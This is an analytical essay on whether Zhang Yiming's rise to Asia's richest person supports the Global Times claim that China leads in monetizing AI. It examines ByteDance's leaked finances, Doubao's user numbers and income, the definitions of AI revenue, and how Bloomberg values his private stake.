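# The claim that China leads in making money from AI, after Zhang Yiming became Asia's richest person

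## ByteDance, the wealth ranking and the ways AI earns money

Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance, the Chinese internet company behind the video apps TikTok and Douyin. On 16 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Zhang, 43, had become Asia's richest person for the first time, with more than $105 billion, ahead of the Indian industrialist Gautam Adani. The ranking comes from the Bloomberg Billionaires Index, a running estimate of the world's largest fortunes. *El multimillonario desarrollador de TikTok desbanca a Adani como el más rico* (Sebastian and Yeung, 2026), the Spanish version of Bloomberg's story, presented the change as a case of fortunes tied to artificial intelligence overtaking those of traditional industry.

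That evening the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming’s ascent to Asia’s richest reflects China’s AI monetization*, by its reporter Zhang Weilan (2026). The article quoted Chinese analysts who saw the ranking as a sign that China's technology companies have an edge in making money from AI.

*TikTok billionaire Zhang Yiming overtakes Gautam Adani to become Asia’s richest person* (Devadasan, 2026) put Zhang's fortune at $105.5 billion and Adani's at $104.8 billion, a gap of less than 1 percent, and ranked them 18th and 20th in the world. In early June, Adani had led by $117.4 billion to $92.8 billion, according to The National (2026). Over the summer, Zhang's estimated fortune rose by about $12.7 billion and Adani's fell by about $12.6 billion. About half of the change in the gap therefore came from Adani's losses, which Chinese AI does not explain.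 Nearly all of Zhang's gain came in September, after American investment firms reported higher values for ByteDance.

Zhang stepped down as ByteDance's chief executive in 2021, telling employees that he was not particularly social and would rather read, listen to music and think about the future. He still owns around 21 percent of the company, as Burleigh (2026) reported in *Billionaire TikTok founder is now the richest person in all of Asia*, and he still has a say in its AI strategy. In July 2026 he told an internal meeting that ByteDance would not train its models on the outputs of leading American models, a shortcut called distillation, even if avoiding it meant trailing Chinese rivals for a while. 董静 (Dong Jing) reported this on a Chinese financial news site in *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*.

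### The company and its figures

Douyin, the company's short-video app in China, still brings in more revenue than any other ByteDance product. TikTok, its counterpart for the rest of the world, supplies most of the company's foreign revenue, which now makes up more than 30 percent of the total. In January 2026 ByteDance sold 80 percent of TikTok's American data-security business to a US-controlled joint venture but kept the part of the American operation that collects the revenue.

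ByteDance's AI products are newer. Doubao is an AI assistant with more than 300 million monthly users as of June 2026, and ByteDance uses the same name for the language models that power it. Seedance is a model that generates video. Volcano Engine, also called Volcengine, is the cloud business through which ByteDance sells its models and computing services to other companies.

ByteDance is not listed on a stock exchange, so it does not have to publish accounts as Meta or Tencent do. Most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks and investors, and the leaked figures for its 2025 profit vary widely. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) cited unnamed people for an estimate of roughly $50 billion. Four months later, Lv (2026), in *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment*, reported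 from a single source that profit had fallen by more than 70 percent, and calculated that this left about $9 billion. By September 2026, the figure in circulation was $42 billion, a rise of 27 percent.

Accounting probably explains the gap. Caixin Global's *ByteDance’s profit plunges 70% on aggressive AI spending* (2026) reports that Li Liang, a Douyin vice president, acknowledged the fall in net profit but attributed it mainly to changes in preferred stock and option costs. Li said that profit excluding those items had grown. Investors in private companies often hold preferred shares that they can convert into ordinary ones, and some accounting rules treat such shares as a debt at their current value. When the company becomes more valuable, the debt grows, and the accounts record the increase as a loss. If this happened at ByteDance, the rising valuation that made Zhang richer also reduced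 his company's reported profit.

*ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, from the technology news site The Information, cites three people with knowledge of the results for the first half of 2026. It reports that revenue rose around 30 percent, to about $120 billion by Dong's summary, and that net profit fell by a single-digit percentage. ByteDance did not comment on the figures, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), a Chinese report of the same leak. These are the best figures available, but they are less certain than an audited statement.

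### The Global Times

The Global Times, which published the claim, belongs to People's Daily Press, an institution directly under the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party. State Media Monitor, a project that tracks state media, describes the group's leaders as Party appointees in its profile *People's Daily*, and found no independent board or legal guarantee of editorial freedom. The Global Times has more latitude than its parent paper and is known for a nationalist tone. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, observed that it is hard to measure how far the paper speaks for the government. The paper seems to be allowed to publish views that other state outlets would rather not voice openly.

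The analysts could be right about AI income regardless of who publishes their views, and the article's 2025 figures, revenue of about $200 billion and profit of $42 billion, match those in Dong's account of the leak. Ownership is still a reason to check what the article leaves out. Zhang Weilan quoted nobody who doubted the claim. She also reported that profit rose 27 percent in 2025 but not that it fell in the first half of 2026, which The Information had reported the day before.

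### How AI earns money

The most familiar way to earn money from AI is the subscription, in which a user pays a fixed fee, usually monthly, for a better version of a product. ByteDance introduced one in June 2026 with Doubao Work, an assistant for professional users with paid plans. Every request takes computing power, so a subscriber who uses the assistant heavily enough can cost the company more than they pay. Free users also add to computing costs but pay no fees.

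With metered access, which the industry calls "model as a service" (MaaS), a developer pays for each token, the small unit of text or other data that a model reads or produces. The developer's software sends requests to the model through an API, an interface between programs. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, a firm that uses 500 million tokens in a month owes $500. Companies mostly buy access to ByteDance's models this way, through ByteDance's own cloud, because it does not release most of them for others to run.

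Token counts are a poor measure of income because they don't show how many of the tokens customers paid for. Contrary Research, in an investor's profile of ByteDance, put Doubao's traffic at about 16.4 trillion tokens a day in May 2025. At the hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, that traffic would have brought in about $6 billion a year if customers had paid for all of it, and nothing if it had all come from free questions in the app.

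Cloud companies also rent out chips and storage for AI, along with tools for training a model or adapting it to a firm's own data. Volcano Engine does this as well as selling models. Adding up the AI revenue of different companies can count the same money twice. If a developer pays a cloud company $60 for computing and uses it to sell $100 of subscriptions, the two companies will report a total of $160 in AI revenue, though the final customers paid only $100.

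**Direct AI revenue** is the money customers pay for AI itself, through subscriptions, pay-per-use access and AI cloud services. **Indirect AI revenue** is the extra income AI brings to another business, for instance through better-targeted advertising or more online sales.

A company can also place advertising or shopping inside an AI product. TikTok's chatbot, Tako, and its AI-written summaries can both lead a user from a question to a purchase, according to ChoZan's *ByteDance AI*, a consultancy's blog post and not a strong source. This income is close to direct AI income, because it would not exist without the AI product and the company can count it separately. But it is still indirect, because advertisers are paying for attention and shoppers for goods.

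AI probably earns the most when it improves a company's existing business. *字节，已经是最大的互联网公司* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, argues that ByteDance's real business has always been selling its users' time to advertisers and merchants, rather than short video. Its algorithms work out what each user likes and direct that user's attention. By its figures, ByteDance's apps take 40 percent of the time people spend on China's 50 leading apps, against 29 percent for Tencent's. A better algorithm can keep people watching for longer or show an advertisement to someone more likely to buy, and advertisers will pay more for that.

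People outside ByteDance can't easily tell how much more it earns because of its algorithm. If sales in TikTok's shop rise by 5 percent after a change to the algorithm, ByteDance can test the effect by leaving some users on the old version and comparing the two groups. Outsiders see total sales at best, and those also rise when the shop opens in a new country or offers discounts.

The comparison also depends on what counts as AI income. ByteDance's feeds ran on machine learning for years before the company launched Doubao. If revenue from every ad placed by an algorithm counts, then much of ByteDance's $200 billion in 2025 qualifies, but so does most of what Meta earns. If only direct AI revenue counts, both totals are much smaller. Either definition is defensible, but it would be unfair to use the broad one for China and the narrow one for the United States.

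### Revenue, run rate, profit and valuation

Reports about AI companies quote four kinds of figure, often side by side. For example, a hypothetical firm that sells AI subscriptions takes in $20 million in January, and its monthly sales grow by the same amount each month until they reach $100 million in December.

Its **revenue** for the year is what customers paid, about $720 million. Its **run rate** in December is that month's revenue multiplied by twelve, or $1.2 billion. Companies also call this annualized revenue or ARR. The run rate gives a fair idea of a fast-growing business's present size, but the firm has not earned $1.2 billion in any year, and it never will if customers leave in the spring. Comparing one company's run rate with another's yearly revenue makes the first look larger than it should, and the faster it is growing, the greater the distortion.

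**Profit** is revenue minus costs. If the firm spent $130 million in December on computing, salaries and marketing, it lost $30 million in its best month ever. Revenue alone doesn't show whether such a loss is a sensible investment in something that will make money later or a sign that the firm sells its product for less than it costs to run.

**Valuation** is an estimate of what the whole company is worth. If an investor pays $300 million for 1 percent of the shares, that price implies a valuation of $30 billion. This is 25 times the run rate and more than 40 times the year's revenue, for a firm that is losing money, so the investor is betting on later years. A founder with a fifth of the shares has $6 billion on paper. If the next investor pays 50 percent more for a similar stake, the founder gains another $3 billion, even if the firm hasn't sold any more subscriptions.

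Because ByteDance is unlisted, its share price comes from few trades. The company regularly buys shares back from its employees, and one buyback valued it at more than $330 billion, according to Arab News' *TikTok owner ByteDance sets valuation at over $330 billion as revenue grows*. Dong's article gives a later estimate of $630 billion, from a firm that tracks trades in private shares. Meta had almost the same revenue as ByteDance in the first half of 2026, $117 billion, but a market value of about $1.7 trillion, so investors were not valuing the two companies on revenue alone.

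The dispute over Zhang's place in the ranking comes down to three questions. The first is whether his fortune reflects income from AI, or mostly the video, advertising and shopping businesses and investors' hopes for what comes next. The second is whether ByteDance's own AI is profitable after computing costs. The third is whether Chinese firms earn more from AI than American ones, where "more" could mean revenue, profit or speed of growth. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. Investors could have bid up ByteDance for its AI while the AI was losing money, and ByteDance's AI could be very profitable while Chinese firms as a group earned far less than American ones.

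## The Chinese analysts' argument

The Global Times article relies on two analysts, Tian Feng and Xiang Ligang. Tian argues that ByteDance was already very good at distributing content, with a huge audience for its apps and algorithms that could predict what each person would like. He says the company has used those strengths to gain an advantage in distributing AI products, and that with Seedance it has turned generative AI, which produces text, images or video, into a business with real cash flow. He concludes from Zhang Yiming's place in the ranking that making money from AI in practice now matters more than the size of a company's models or funding rounds.

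Xiang gives more credit to Zhang Yiming, whom he counts among the Chinese entrepreneurs with the clearest understanding of technology. He says ByteDance has invested in computing power and algorithms, but also has access to hundreds of millions of users and knows how to earn money from an app. He thinks this combination puts ByteDance ahead of many other AI companies.

Neither man appears to work for ByteDance. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, and was the founding dean of a similar institute at Alibaba Cloud, according to a biography from SingCham Shanghai, a Singaporean business chamber. Alibaba Cloud competes with Volcano Engine, so he is not praising a former employer. A second biography, on a Chinese University of Hong Kong conference site, also lists work in research groups for China's science ministry. He now runs an institute whose name means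 "fast and slow thinking". In *田丰:马斯克未来启示,“十五五”AI新趋势与新动能*, he answers questions from an unnamed Global 500 company and predicts that AI agents will exchange value in tokens by 2030. His work gives him a reason to describe AI as profitable, but not to favour ByteDance.

Less is known about Xiang's interests. Zhang Weilan introduces him as director-general of the Information Consumption Alliance in Beijing but doesn't name its members or funders. "Information consumption" is a Chinese policy term for spending on digital products and services, and given its name, the alliance presumably wants to increase that spending.

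### From ByteDance to China

Set out in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. Before generative AI, ByteDance had a huge audience, strong recommendation algorithms and long practice in earning money from both.
2. These strengths let it win users for AI products more cheaply than a company that starts without an audience.
3. Its AI products, above all Seedance, now earn real money.
4. Investors value ByteDance more highly for that reason, which made Zhang Yiming Asia's richest person.
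5. **Other Chinese technology companies have the same strengths and use them in the same way.**
6. American companies do this less well.

The conclusion is that China has an edge in making money from AI.

Tian and Xiang argue mainly for the premises about ByteDance. The step from ByteDance to China, in bold above, comes mostly from Zhang Weilan, who writes that the ranking signals how Chinese technology companies in general are converting old strengths into AI products. The headline then attributes the edge to China. As Zhang Weilan reports it, Xiang compares ByteDance only with other AI companies, many of which are Chinese. Tian does speak of China as a whole when he describes capital moving into chips and robots, but that claim is about where investors put their money. The article contains no AI revenue figures and no comparison with American firms.

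The argument that ByteDance is ahead makes it harder to conclude that China is ahead. If ByteDance leads because it owns Douyin, then a Chinese AI company without a popular app, such as DeepSeek, doesn't share the advantage. By the same reasoning, Meta and Google should share it because they have enormous audiences.

The article also misstates ByteDance's growth, saying that revenue in 2025 "grew about $200 billion", or 29 percent. Both numbers could be true only if revenue in 2024 had been about $690 billion. The $200 billion was the total for 2025, as 虎嗅's *从130亿美元到1050亿美元 张一鸣的钱为什么越来越多* (2026) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal. At 29 percent growth, the increase was about $45 billion, and it came from everything ByteDance sells. Foreign revenue grew by nearly 50 percent and domestic revenue by around 20 percent, so the company grew fastest abroad, where its main product is TikTok,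 not Doubao.

### How an audience could become AI income

ByteDance has built one product on the strengths of another before. It launched Toutiao, a news app with personalized recommendations, in August 2012. Four years later the app had more than 550 million users, and ByteDance applied the same model to short video with Douyin, according to 雷达财经's *7000亿登顶亚洲首富，张一鸣“走对了每一步”？* (2026). Tian in effect argues that Doubao and Seedance are the next step.

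ByteDance first saves on the cost of winning users. Douyin had 1.03 billion monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile in 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). A new AI company has to buy advertising to reach these people, while ByteDance can promote its assistant in Douyin's feed and use its algorithms to pick out the users most likely to try it. ByteDance gives up the money it could have made by selling that space to an advertiser, but this probably costs it less than a rival would pay for the same space.

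Use of the assistant then produces data. Guo Tao, an investor quoted in 钛媒体's *豆包收费背后* (2026), says that Doubao's free version helps ByteDance improve its models as well as attract traffic. Questions that users rephrase or abandon can show engineers where a model fails. The signal is probably weaker than on Douyin, where swiping past a video clearly shows a loss of interest. A user may leave a chat because they got the answer they wanted, or a wrong one that they believed.

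The last step is to turn use into sales. In October 2026, ahead of China's largest shopping festival, Doubao began to show Douyin's live shopping broadcasts inside chats, where users could order without leaving the app. 字母榜's *为了带货，豆包先开口了* (2026) also found that the assistant offered shopping coupons in an unrelated conversation, using colder weather as a pretext. A carton of milk that cost 113 yuan on Douyin cost 102 yuan through Doubao, because Doubao added its own subsidy. Until ByteDance withdraws the discounts, it is hard to know how much of this shopping is a new habit and how much is due to the lower price.

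### Doubao's growth

Doubao's audience has grown quickly. Most reports on the ranking say it has "more than 300 million" monthly users, which understates the total. QuestMobile estimated 345 million for March 2026 and 382 million for June. *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026) reports 419 million for September. Monthly users fell by 6.1 million in May, when news spread that ByteDance would start charging for some features, but recovered the next month.

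The comparison with rivals gives Tian's argument some support, but it also shows that an audience is not enough.

| AI app | Owner's large existing app | AI app's monthly users, June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Doubao | Douyin, 1.03 billion users | 382 million | 419 million |
| Qianwen | Taobao, 983 million users | 167 million | 158 million |
| DeepSeek | None | 130 million | 123 million |

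Alibaba, which owns Qianwen and the shopping app Taobao, had nearly as large an audience to draw on as ByteDance. Yet Qianwen has well under half as many users as Doubao and isn't far ahead of DeepSeek, which had no existing app behind it. Tencent's WeChat has more users than Douyin, but Tencent's assistant, Yuanbao, is not among the top three. ByteDance must have done something else well, such as making a better free product or promoting it harder. This fits Xiang's emphasis on the company's skill, but it weakens the idea that Chinese platforms in general can turn an audience into AI users.

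The table leaves out the AI features that those rivals have built into existing apps, such as WeChat and the payment app Alipay. QuestMobile counts 639 million monthly users of this kind of feature in China, more than the 546 million who use separate AI apps. ByteDance's lead in separate apps may partly reflect its rivals' choice to put AI in existing apps instead.

Average use of Doubao also fell as its audience grew. In September the average user opened the app 72 times and spent 132.5 minutes in it, down 6.1 and 7.8 percent from June, while the time each DeepSeek user spent rose by 9.5 percent, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). Multiplying users by minutes suggests that total time in Doubao grew by only about 1 percent over the summer, although its audience grew by almost 10 percent. The fall may only reflect newer users who use the app less,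 which is normal as an app spreads, but advertisers and shops care about time spent as well as the number of users.

The larger gap in the argument is that Doubao's many users bring in little money. In June, 高洪浩 and 陈佳惠 (2026) reported in *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%* that the app earned less than 1 million yuan (roughly $150,000) a day, mostly from shopping commissions. With more than 200 million daily users, that is about half a Chinese cent per user per day. They estimated that computing cost the app tens of millions of yuan a day. Shoppers bought only about 10 million yuan of goods a day through it. The two reporters think this is because most people shop for pleasure, so few want an AI to do it for them. They cite Huang Zheng, the founder of the shopping company Pinduoduo, who compared shopping to Disneyland.

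Their report predates Doubao's paid plans and the October link to live shopping, so Doubao's income is probably higher now. It would have to be many times higher for Doubao itself to support the claim of an edge in monetization. This may be why Tian chose Seedance as his example of real cash flow. However, Tan Dai, who runs Volcano Engine, said in June that the circulating figures for Seedance's revenue were all wrong and too high, according to 摩根商研所's *2亿人用不活一个豆包* (2026).

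### What AI adds to advertising and shopping

Each time someone opens Douyin, a ranking model estimates how likely they are to watch, click or buy each of many items, and the app shows the items with the best scores. ByteDance's engineers have published results from A/B tests, which compare users of a newer ranking model with users of an older one.

*RankMixer* (2025) describes how ByteDance replaced an advertising model of 16 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, with one of 1 billion. *TokenMixer-Large* (2026) describes a later increase to 7 billion. With the larger model, ByteDance's satisfaction score for advertisers rose by 2 percent. Similar upgrades raised orders in Douyin's live shopping by 1.66 percent, sales value per person by 2.98 percent and revenue from other live broadcasts by 1.4 percent.

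Another change reduces the amount of computing needed. ByteDance used to run many separate ranking models, and each had to process a user's long history of views and purchases. *SepLRM* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a single large model that processes the history once and stores a compressed version for the others to use. In tests, one measure of value to advertisers rose by 2.1 percent, and shopping sales rose by 0.35 to 4.81 percent.

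These percentages are small, but they apply to a very large business. If a 2 percent improvement in ad selection raised advertising revenue by 2 percent, it would add $2 billion a year for every $100 billion of advertising. That is about as much as the highest reported run rate for Seedance, and it would come from changing software that ByteDance already had.

The real gain is probably smaller. ByteDance's scores for advertisers are not revenue, and an A/B test can overstate the effect on total spending. If an advertiser has a fixed budget, some of the extra money the new model attracts may come from the old model's share, and that part of the gain disappears once every user has the new model. Engineers also tend to publish the upgrades that worked. Further gains also become more expensive. Chen and colleagues note that results improve more slowly than computing grows, while costs rise at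 least almost as fast as computing does.

These models learn from what people watch, click and buy on ByteDance's platforms, so the company would have most of the gain even if nobody used Doubao. This also complicates Tian's account, because the indirect income, though real, is poor evidence of an advantage in distributing new AI products.

### Whether the indirect income should count

The analysts' case is much stronger if this income counts, and there is a good argument that it should, since money from an advertiser is worth as much as money from a subscriber. The National observed that Chinese users have been unwilling to pay for online services, so a Chinese company might sensibly give its assistant away and earn from advertising and shopping. Counting only subscriptions would then miss most of what AI earns in China.

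But in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, ByteDance's recommendation algorithms were already helping it earn about $61.7 billion in revenue, according to 牛刀财经's *43岁的张一鸣问鼎亚洲首富* (2026). It makes more sense to count only what newer models add, which the A/B tests are meant to measure.

Old and new AI overlap, however. *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each advertisement a short code made of tokens. To choose an advertisement, the model generates a code one token at a time, much as a language model generates a sentence, and then looks up the advertisements that match. The system serves hundreds of millions of people a day on Douyin. At least some of ByteDance's indirect income now comes from generative methods, so critics can't dismiss all of it as old technology.

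A stronger objection to the analysts' argument is that American platforms gain in the same way. Meta and Google also use AI to choose advertisements, and the model that RankMixer replaced at ByteDance combined DLRM and DCN, designs from researchers at Facebook and Google. Including indirect income would help the Chinese side only if AI added more to ByteDance's business than to Meta's. ByteDance's published tests can't show this because they use the company's own scores and compare its models only with its earlier ones.

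### Support and dissent in China

Versions of the analysts' view were in the Chinese press well before September. In *张一鸣6288亿身家 中国造富逻辑已变*, a newspaper commentary from Hangzhou, 陈平 (2026) used ByteDance's valuation to argue that wealth is now made in a new way across China. But 陈平 holds that investors are paying for ByteDance's technology rather than its traffic, whereas Tian thinks the traffic made the technology profitable. The commentary also cites OpenAI as an example of the same trend, which would make the trend worldwide.

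北京商报's *AI重构大消费|大模型，字节跳动撬动消费新增量* (2026) comes closer to Tian's point about practical use. Tan Dai told the paper that the value each token creates is rising faster than its price. He added that customers now use Seedance much more on working days than at weekends, which suggests they use it for their jobs. Tan sells these services, so he has an interest in saying so, but the weekday pattern is at least a sign of commercial demand.

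The same article cites a study by the consultancy PwC, which found Chinese companies ahead of the global level in expanding their use of AI but behind in its more advanced forms. Unlike the Global Times article, the study compares China with the rest of the world. But it covers companies that use AI, and these can be ahead even if the companies that sell it to them earn very little. Low prices would make both more likely.

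Other Chinese writers doubt that the audience is such an advantage. A June article on 虎嗅网 points out that an app like WeChat or Douyin costs less per user as it grows because its fixed costs are shared, while a chatbot's computing bill keeps growing with its audience. Advertising also fits poorly into a chatbot's answers. If this is right, ByteDance's experience with video may be a misleading guide to what Doubao can earn. Cheaper computing would weaken the objection, but it would also help rivals.

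Linda产业笔记 (2026) gave the most direct reply to Tian the morning after the ranking. *张一鸣的1050亿，是市场预支给他的* argues that Zhang Yiming's fortune is an advance from the market on money that ByteDance has yet to earn. ByteDance's profit fell in the first half of 2026 while its valuation rose. Linda attributes this to investors who fear missing out on AI more than they fear a bad investment, and so reward ByteDance for the size of its bet. Linda considers the income from Doubao and Seedance far too small to justify the rise, and takes the ranking as a sign that expectations still matter more to investors than monetization. Like Tian, Linda gives no figure for what the two products earn.

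## What Zhang Yiming's fortune measures

Linda views the fortune as an advance on future earnings. That view can be checked against the numbers, because most of Zhang Yiming's wealth is his stake of about 21 percent in ByteDance. His place in the ranking depends on Bloomberg's estimate of ByteDance's value.

### How Bloomberg values an unlisted stake

When a billionaire owns shares in a listed company, Bloomberg multiplies them by the day's closing price. ByteDance is private, so Bloomberg has to estimate what its shares are worth. Chelsea Morin, a consultant who has written about the methods behind rich lists, explains that Bloomberg usually values private companies by comparing them with similar listed companies. If investors pay $20 for each dollar of profit at the listed companies, a private company with $1 billion of profit is valued at $20 billion. Bloomberg then takes 5 percent off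 most private companies because their shares are harder to sell, and may take off more if the assets are in a risky country. It adjusts the value daily as the share prices of similar companies move.

To value ByteDance, Bloomberg also uses marks, the values that investment funds assign in their accounts to stakes in unlisted companies. Funds run by the large American investment firms BlackRock, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price own ByteDance shares and have to report what those shares are worth even when nobody has offered to buy them. The firms' staff typically estimate a price from recent trades, ByteDance's results and the share prices of similar companies. The funds are probably all working from the same few trades, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. A general rise in technology shares can also raise a mark when nothing has changed at ByteDance.

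Bloomberg also adjusts for political risk. It began taking 25 percent off ByteDance's value after the US House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2024 to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. According to The National, Bloomberg cut this discount to 10 percent on 2 June 2026, after ByteDance transferred parts of TikTok's American business to a group led by the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX.

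### What ByteDance is worth

If 21 percent of ByteDance is worth $105.5 billion, the whole company is worth about $502 billion. The $630 billion estimate based on private share trades comes from the firm Caplight, according to the Hong Kong report *字節跳動上半年純利據報降 營收按年增30%* (now財經, 2026).

Bloomberg's discounts could explain most of the gap. If the 10 percent discount still applied in September, Bloomberg started from a valuation of about $558 billion. If it also took off the usual 5 percent for shares that are hard to sell, it started from about $588 billion. The reports on the September ranking don't include the discounts Bloomberg used, so this is only a plausible reconstruction. The calculation is also rough because 21 percent is rounded, and half a percentage point either way changes the implied value by about $12 billion. Any cash or other investments that Bloomberg counted would lower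 ByteDance's implied value.

Caplight's figure isn't necessarily the right one either. In 2026 people put very different prices on ByteDance:

| Source of the price | Date | Value of ByteDance | Value of a 21 percent stake |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ByteDance's earlier buyback | 2025 | about $330 billion | $69 billion |
| General Atlantic's planned share sale | February 2026 | $550 billion | $116 billion |
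| Bloomberg's estimate of Zhang's wealth | September 2026 | about $502 billion | $105.5 billion |
| Caplight's estimate | September 2026 | $630 billion | $132 billion |
| ByteDance's latest buyback | November 2026 | about $400 billion | $84 billion |

The investment firm General Atlantic planned its sale in February, and a later private deal valued ByteDance at more than $600 billion, according to 凤凰网's *段永平：字节跳动确实很强 估值6000亿美元我会有兴趣* (2026). Both figures come from unnamed people, and ByteDance has not commented on them. The buyback is better documented. The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation* cites a letter to shareholders in which ByteDance offers to buy up to $6 billion of shares for 20 percent more per share than a year earlier.

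ByteDance's own price is much lower than the private ones. *字节跳动4000亿估值回购*, a contributor's article on the Chinese business site 钛媒体, argues that the company is being deliberately cautious, so that shareholders don't expect more than it can deliver while AI spending holds down profit. A simpler explanation is that ByteDance is the buyer, and a lower price gets it more shares for its money. It can offer a low price because employees and early investors have few other ways to sell. Private trades probably overstate the company's value, because few shares come up for sale and the keenest buyers set the price. The contributor thinks some of those buyers are paying extra for fear of missing out.

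Zhang's wealth differs by $48 billion between the buyback price and Caplight's, and he led Gautam Adani by $0.7 billion in September, so his rank depended on which price Bloomberg chose. A stock-market listing would give everyone the same price to work from. But ByteDance is in no hurry to list, and the deadline for doing so has moved to 2030, according to Ζαφειροπούλου (2026), in *Στα 400 δισ. δολάρια η αποτίμηση της ByteDance*.

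### How the fortune grew

Bloomberg's first estimate of Zhang's wealth, in March 2019, was $13 billion. By 2021 it was about $44.5 billion, the South China Morning Post reported, after a year in which ByteDance more than doubled its revenue. About a third of the $92 billion that Zhang has gained since 2019 came before ChatGPT existed, from apps such as Douyin and TikTok, whose algorithms are AI only in the broad sense. The headline of Burleigh's article credits AI with the whole gain.

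The fortune then stopped growing for about three years. The Hurun Research Institute, which publishes an annual list of China's richest people, put Zhang's wealth at $52.8 billion in October 2021, according to Fortune (2021), and at $49.3 billion in October 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Founder of TikTok Owner ByteDance Jumps to Top of China's Rich List*. Over the same years, the AI boom began and ByteDance's annual revenue more than doubled, from $61.7 billion to about $155 billion. The most likely reasons his fortune didn't grow too are pressure on technology companies in China and the threat of a TikTok ban in America.

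In March 2025 Zhang became China's richest person on Bloomberg's index for the first time, with $57.5 billion, as Asia News Network's *ByteDance founder becomes China’s richest person* (2025) reported. Bloomberg made its largest single increase on 2 June 2026, raising its estimate by more than $24 billion to $92.8 billion. It had analysed new valuations from BlackRock, Fidelity, T. Rowe Price, General Atlantic and HSG, a Chinese investment firm, and it also cut the political discount.

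The effect of the discount can be worked out separately. Bloomberg had been counting 75 cents of each dollar of ByteDance's value and now counted 90, which raises the result by a fifth. Zhang had been worth a little under $69 billion, and a fifth of that is about $14 billion. So more than half of the jump came from Bloomberg's judgment that TikTok was in less danger, and only around $10 billion from higher valuations by investors. (The sum treats his whole fortune as ByteDance shares.)

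The analysts quoted that day disagreed about the cause. Ke Yan of DZT Research, a firm in Singapore, credited the end of the uncertainty over TikTok in America. Amy Lin of Capital Securities in Shanghai pointed to ByteDance's strong business and Doubao's success, and played down the American side. The figures fit Ke's explanation better. The deal was also good for ByteDance, because it removed most of the threat and let the company keep the part of the American business that collects the revenue.

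The September gain of about $12 billion is more likely to reflect AI. The TikTok deal was months old by then, and no report mentions a further cut in the discount. Devadasan attributes the gain to new marks from the same three American firms. In Burleigh's article, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, credits Zhang with doubling down on AI. But the funds didn't publicly explain their marks. They may have been thinking of Doubao, or of the 30 percent rise in ByteDance's revenue in the first half of the year.

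Without the June decision, the September valuations would not have made Zhang Asia's richest person. Under the old 25 percent discount, his fortune in September would have been about $88 billion, some $17 billion less than Adani's.

### Adani, Son and the rival index

Zhang also needed Adani's losses over the summer to reach first place. The size of those losses depends on Adani's June fortune, which Bloomberg put at $117.4 billion, according to Business Today and The National. *TikTok owner Zhang Yiming becomes Asia’s second-richest person* (2026), a summary on ChinaTechNews, gives $97.9 billion instead. If that were correct, Adani's fortune would have grown over the summer and Zhang would have passed him entirely through his own gains. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because the two outlets that give it were closely following Bloomberg's story. Burleigh and Devadasan give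 the same September figure for Adani. If Adani had kept the $117.4 billion he had in June, Zhang would have been almost $12 billion short of first place.

Forbes runs a competing index, and its estimates can differ widely from Bloomberg's. In the first week of June it valued Adani's fortune at $89.2 billion, according to IANS's *Gautam Adani is richest in Asia with net worth at $89.2 billion* (2026). That was about $28 billion less than Bloomberg's estimate, even though Adani's main companies are listed and their share prices are public. Given that gap, the two indexes' estimates of Zhang's fortune are unlikely to be accurate to within 1 percent.

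Forbes ranked Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, as Asia's richest person on 2 June. He had lost first place by 4 June, when SoftBank's shares fell by about 11 percent and his fortune by $13.2 billion, according to 每日经济新闻's *亚洲首富只当了3天，孙正义“跌落神坛”？* (2026). SoftBank's shares had soared because of a rise in the chip designer Arm and rumours that OpenAI, in which SoftBank had invested more than $60 billion over the past year, would soon go public. First place in the ranking therefore doesn't prove that a country is good at making money from AI, since Son reached it largely because of an American company.

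In early November, Forbes ranked the Indian industrialist Mukesh Ambani first in Asia with $88.8 billion, followed by Zhang with $84 billion and Adani with $79.2 billion (Noveliana, 2026, *10 Orang Terkaya di Asia November 2026, Ada Mukesh Ambani*). Son had dropped to sixth. Zhang had led Bloomberg's index seven weeks earlier, in mid-September. Forbes's figure for Zhang equals 21 percent of $400 billion, the valuation ByteDance chose for its buyback. This may be a coincidence, since the buyback became public later, but the figure suggests that Forbes values the company more cautiously than Bloomberg does.

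### AI or falling political risk

Hurun's chairman, Rupert Hoogewerf, states the AI explanation most clearly. Hurun's October 2026 list put Zhang's fortune at $100 billion, up 43 percent in a year, and Hoogewerf said that "almost all of it" came "on the back of AI", according to AsiaOne's *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming reclaims top spot in China's rich list* (2026). EconoTimes' *Zhang Yiming Tops Hurun’s 2026 China Rich List at US$99.7 Billion* (2026) dates Hurun's figures to 1 September. The gain therefore doesn't depend on the valuations that moved Bloomberg's index later that month.

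Others see a cheap advertising and shopping company whose price rose as the danger to TikTok faded. Ke Yan said in June that ByteDance still looked cheap for its results, even after Bloomberg's revaluation. In November the Chinese investor Duan Yongping said he would be interested in the shares at a valuation of about $600 billion, and praised the company's strength in general. His comment is weak evidence because 凤凰网 reports only a short reply to a question on social media, in which he did not explain his reasoning.

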